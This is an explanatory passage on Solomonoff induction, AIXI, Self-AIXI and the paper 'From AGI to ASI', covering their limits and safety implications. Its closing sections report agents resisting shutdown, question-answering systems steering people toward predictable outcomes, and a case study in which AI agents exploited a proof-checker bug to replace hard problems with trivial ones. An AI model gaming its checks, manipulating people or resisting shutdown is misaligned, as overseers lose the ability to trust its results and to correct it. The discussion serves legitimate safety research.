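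Random programs also rarely produce anything people care about. A random program could print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance of picking one that does is negligible. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, developers can favour some programs without losing universality, as long as every program keeps some chance of being picked. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which suits the tasks people want done. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that these models' ability to learn from their prompts may be a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction".

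### Self-AIXI

A predictor becomes an AIXI-like agent only with a reward and a way to choose actions. Imitating people who act well is not always enough. Suppose a model is trained on medical transcripts in which doctors prescribe antibiotics to exactly the half of patients who have a bacterial infection. The doctors identify these patients with a test that the transcripts leave out. Without the test results, the model prescribes antibiotics at random, half the time. After prescribing them, it predicts with certainty that the infection is bacterial, because only patients with bacterial infections received antibiotics in its training data.

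Pedro Ortega and several co-authors, including Legg and Hutter, analysed such self-delusions in 2021. AIXI avoids them because the programs in its prior take its actions as input instead of predicting them.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent that uses prediction in place of most of AIXI's search through possible plans. Their Self-AIXI has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It treats its past actions as data about how it will act in future. After a history h, it takes the action a with the highest value of

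Q(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π | h) × Σ_ν w(ν | h) × Q(h, a; π, ν).

Here π is a possible policy and ν a possible environment, and ω and w are their current probabilities. The last term is the agent's expected reward in ν if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Self-AIXI maximises only over its current action and predicts its later ones, whereas AIXI assumes that it will choose the best actions later. Because Self-AIXI keeps its hypotheses about policies separate from its hypotheses about environments, it does not treat its own action as evidence about the environment, so it avoids the mistake in the medical example.

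For example, suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.3 or pick up a key, which brings a reward of 1 if it then opens a door. If it predicts that it would open the door only 20% of the time, the key is worth 0.2 and it takes the 0.3. But if it ever holds the key, it will open the door, because that is now the best single action. Doing so raises its estimate of how often it would open the door, and once that estimate exceeds 30%, it picks up the key deliberately.

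MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board and video games, similarly improves by training a network to predict the moves its search selects. Catt and colleagues wanted to explain why this practice works, since developers had adopted it without much theory.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses. Another is, roughly, that the reward it is expected to lose through later mistakes is not much greater after the actions it rejects than after those it takes. This excludes, for example, an agent that never picks up a key and so never learns that the key would open a door. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the second assumption holds except in exotic cases. In experiments with simplified versions of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally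 well in two.

Self-AIXI is no easier to build than AIXI, since it still averages over every computable environment. It matters for language models because an ideal agent can, in theory, do most of its work by prediction, which is what these models learn first.

### AIXI as the top of a scale

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and later revised, applies these ideas to how AI might develop after it reaches human level. Its 14 authors, who include Legg, Hutter and Orseau, use the Legg–Hutter measure to describe a scale with three main points.

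| Point on the scale | What it means |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | About as capable as the median person at most mental tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Reliably better than tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years with the technology of 2010, and perhaps ten times as fast |
| Universal AI | AIXI, which has the highest possible score |

Legg, Hutter and their co-authors use the measure to make sense of the idea that intelligence can keep increasing well beyond human level. They do not apply it literally, and they do not need to set an exact threshold for each point.

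They warn against comparing AIXI directly with a finished language model. AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no data, so its counterpart is a network's design and training procedure. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might score higher on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to score higher only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks.

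Legg, Hutter and their co-authors cite Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, for the view that training on internet text approximates universal compression with limited resources. On this view, adding explicit planning would produce a general agent. They leave open how far current agent software provides such planning, and how far models learn it implicitly when trained with rewards. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to reaching superintelligence with present methods, but call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

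They also concede several shortcomings of the theory:

- Deriving practical algorithms from AIXI that scale well "remains elusive". They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not tell engineers how to build a modern engine.
- Modern AI is arguably not driven mainly by universal AI theory.
- AIXI cannot regard itself as part of its environment, although newer versions of the theory address this.
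- Average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in ours, and the choice of universal machine may matter in practice.

The alternative frameworks they list include Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and two from MIRI, reflective oracles and logical induction. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

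### How far the resemblance goes

A sceptic can accept the coin example and still doubt that it explains much about real models. The example shows that ideal training produces a Bayesian predictor for whatever sources generated the data. Solomonoff's guarantees also require those sources to include every program, with shorter programs weighted more, but human writing is a much more specific source.

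Developers often penalise large weights when training a network, which may introduce a preference for simplicity in another way. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that the network with the best balance of small weights and accurate predictions compresses data about as well as the best short program. The result holds only in the limit of ever more complex tasks, with a carefully chosen penalty. It also assumes that training finds the best network, which real training does not guarantee.

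Real models can be tested as compressors, since a symbol to which a model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports that large general-purpose models compress data well, but do worse than standard compression programs once their own size counts. A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 2 gigabytes, which is already twice the size of a 1-gigabyte file it might compress. This comparison is harsh, because the same model can compress any number of files. The paper also reports that small models trained for the study on text, images and audio usually did poorly on a type of data they had not seen, unlike large models. This fits the claim that prediction becomes more universal with scale.

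In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out what happens when a network falls slightly short of the ideal predictor. Suppose its predictions match Solomonoff's except after one opening with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million. After that opening, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 10,000 bits. This adds at most 10,000 bits to its loss, but the opening is so rare that its average total loss rises by less than 0.01 bits.

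In an environment that always begins with this opening, the network makes 10,000 blind guesses. Its total squared error, measured as in Solomonoff's theorem, is at least 2,500. If the environment has a weight of 2^(−20), the ideal predictor's total is at most about 7. Li and Teng proved that the possible extra error doubles with each extra bit of an environment's complexity. But when they averaged over all environments by weight, the extra error never exceeded the extra loss.

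A model can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly in rare situations. This seriously limits what Solomonoff's theorem implies about real networks, particularly where safety depends on unusual cases. Developers can reduce the problem by adding examples of rare but important tasks. If such tasks make up 1% of the training data, the guarantee for them depends on that 1%, however rare they were before.

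*From AGI to ASI* itself contains another objection. Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors, suggests that models trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. A model trained only on texts from before Newton, for example, seems unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Solomonoff's predictor has no such limit in principle, because its hypotheses include programs that use concepts nobody has thought of. Whether current methods have this limit is an open question, and *From AGI to ASI* suggests that learning through interaction with the world might overcome it.

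The resemblance is weakest for goals. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but a perfect predictor of human text has no reward to maximise. The experiments on reward-seeking give some reason to expect models to seek high grades after further training, but the theory of prediction does not. That theory helps explain why training on varied data produces broad abilities, but gives much less reason to expect a language model to behave like AIXI.

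### Safety in "From AGI to ASI"

To keep their subject manageable, Legg, Hutter and their co-authors assume that researchers will solve alignment well enough for AI development to continue. They stress that this is not "a light assumption". They add that unsolved safety problems could slow progress, because people cannot make good use of systems they cannot control.

Legg, Hutter and their co-authors accept Omohundro's argument that agents with very different goals may seek resources and resist being switched off. They describe resistance to shutdown as a technical problem with "known theoretical solutions", citing MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility and Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptible agents. This is generous, since the MIRI paper left the problem open and Orseau and Armstrong's theorems depend on restrictive conditions. Legg, Hutter and their co-authors acknowledge, however,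 that no one has turned these results into practical guarantees for the most capable systems.

They also return to the delusion box and to Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. They expect such an agent to avoid irreversible changes and favour cooperation, because sharing knowledge does not use it up. But they do not answer Hibbard's objection that the agent might still do harm in order to learn.

Restricting a system to answering questions may not make it safer, because its answers are actions too. If its goal is to predict accurately, it may have an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to steer people towards questions with predictable answers. Training on a fixed collection of text gives a model no such incentive, because its output cannot change that text. This incentive could arise if later training rewarded the model for predicting events that its answers had influenced.

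The most concrete warning is that a capable system may find flaws in the tests used to measure it. The Legg–Hutter measure covers infinitely many environments, but developers have to use a finite set of tests. *From AGI to ASI* describes a 2026 case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats or get the experimenters to step in.
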